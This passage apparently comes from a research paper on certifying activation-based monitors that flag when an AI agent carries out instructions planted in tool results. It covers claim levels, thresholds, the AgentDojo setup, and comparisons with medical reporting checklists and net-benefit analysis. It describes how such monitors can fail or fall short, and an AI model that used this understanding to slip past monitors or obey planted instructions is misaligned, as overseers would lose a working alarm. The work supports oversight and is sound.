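2. Restricted predictive value means that the monitor improves on a strong baseline limited to information visible at the same moment. The confidence interval for the improvement must exclude zero.
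3. Alarm-policy validity means that the monitor works as an alarm. This takes an independently chosen threshold, measured error rates within their limits, enough positive cases, a check on whether the threshold transfers, and a statement of costs.

Before claiming any level, the developer must fix eight things. The last column shows Gao's choices for AgentDojo.

| Field | What it fixes | AgentDojo |
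|---|---|---|
| Target | The event or property to predict | The agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a baseline without activations may see | The visible history up to and including the tool result |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | The moment of scoring | The first request to the model after the tool result |
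| Unit | What an alarm counts against | One security case, with ten attempts |
| Comparator | The baseline to beat | Text and tool features, plus forecasts from a larger language model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | The highest safe score in each of 100 separate cases |
| Cost | Computing, human review and harm from intervening | Review and blocking costs not measured |

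Changing any field changes the claim, so evidence for one version does not support another without a further assumption. A program assigns each monitor the highest level its evidence supports. The program cannot retrain the monitor or search for a better threshold.

None of the four tests reached the third level. Models Under Pressure and LASR reached the second level because adding activations clearly improved recall over the baseline. AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench reached only the first level because neither showed a clear improvement.

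The system is an imperfect fit for joint targets in two ways. A monitor that met every error limit but did no better than the baseline would stay at the first level. That makes sense for a researcher claiming that activations improve on the baseline, but an operator may only need to know whether the monitor works. The eight fields also omit prevalence, so an operator with a precision target has to add it.

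A more widely useful rule applies when there are too few calibration data to certify any threshold. The monitor abstains, and the developer reports that no threshold could be certified. A usable threshold may still exist, so it remains unknown whether the targets can be met. Gogulapati's "not certified" serves the same purpose. Abstaining keeps the record accurate but leaves the system without an alarm, so the operator needs another safeguard. Gao suggests restricting the agent's permissions and escalating cases.

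### What reporting guidelines require

Medical journals already use checklists for studies of this kind. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate a model for diagnosis or prognosis. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition.

TRIPOD+AI has good guidance on external validation. It requires researchers who test a model on new data to identify how those data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. They must also compare the distributions of important predictors and of the outcome, and the outcome comparison shows whether prevalence has changed. They must report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe any recalibration and its results.

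The checklist is weaker on thresholds. Under one item, researchers should explain any classification and "how the thresholds were identified", but this applies only to studies that develop a model. No matching item covers a separate team testing an existing threshold on new patients. The checklist also doesn't include reporting a performance target, or whether another threshold could have met it. An evaluation could apparently satisfy the checklist with an AUROC and a calibration plot, while omitting precision and recall at the threshold doctors use. Collins and colleagues describe the items as minimum recommendations, so researchers can add this information.

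STARD-AI keeps the core principles of the older STARD guideline and adds emphasis on data origin, annotation and external evaluation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* explains that STARD 2015 requires either a table of test results against the true condition or the distribution of results. The full distribution of scores in each class lets a reader calculate precision and recall at every threshold. A table at one threshold also meets this requirement, but it often shows only that a target was missed.

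Some specialists ask for more. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that studies specify their thresholds in advance and explain how they handle abstentions, and it warns that completing a checklist does not certify that a system is clinically useful. However, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use. Adding one line that gives the targets and one of the four verdicts would close most of the gap.

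### Costs instead of targets

Some people would object that fixed targets are the wrong test, because a precision of 0.9 is often just a round number and a detector that misses it may still do far more good than harm. They would have operators choose the threshold that best balances the benefit of each true positive against the harm of each false alarm.

A common measure of that balance is net benefit:

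net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × p/(1 − p).

Here N is the number of inputs, and p is the lowest probability of a positive at which the decision-maker would act. A doctor who would order a biopsy only if the chance of cancer is at least 10% has a p of 0.1, and so would accept up to nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero. A decision curve plots net benefit against p, so people with different priorities can each find the net benefit at their own p.

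In the completed example, with p at 0.1, the carried-over threshold has a net benefit of (180 − 129/9)/10,000, or 0.0166. That is equivalent to finding 166 of the 200 positives with no false alarms. Flagging every input would have a net benefit of −0.089. The best threshold is about 2.23, almost the same as the one in use. An operator with these priorities should keep the detector and its threshold, even though precision is 0.58 and the target was 0.9.

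This is a strong argument against treating a missed target as proof that a detector is useless. Net benefit also accounts for prevalence automatically, and there is always a best threshold to report. Collins and colleagues include clinical utility, such as decision curves, among the kinds of performance researchers might measure.

But net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight. That fails when staff have limited time, because alarms beyond what they can review may delay or hide the useful ones. The developers of the severe sepsis alert described earlier set a limit of 15 false alarms a day for a similar reason. Other operators have to promise an error rate to a customer or regulator before they have any results. The costs of errors may also be unknown, or fall on people who have no say in choosing p. Gao gives one formulation with a fixed limit on false alarms and another with declared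 costs, and uses the fixed limit without having measured the cost of a false review or a blocked action.

An operator who switches to costs still needs to commit in advance. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed positive, p is 0.5. The best threshold in the example is then about 2.86, with a net benefit of 0.0127 compared with 0.0051 at 2.22. Someone who chose p after seeing the results could defend either threshold, just as someone who chose the target afterwards could declare it met. An operator who fixes both p and the target beforehand can report that the detector missed its precision target and is still worth running.
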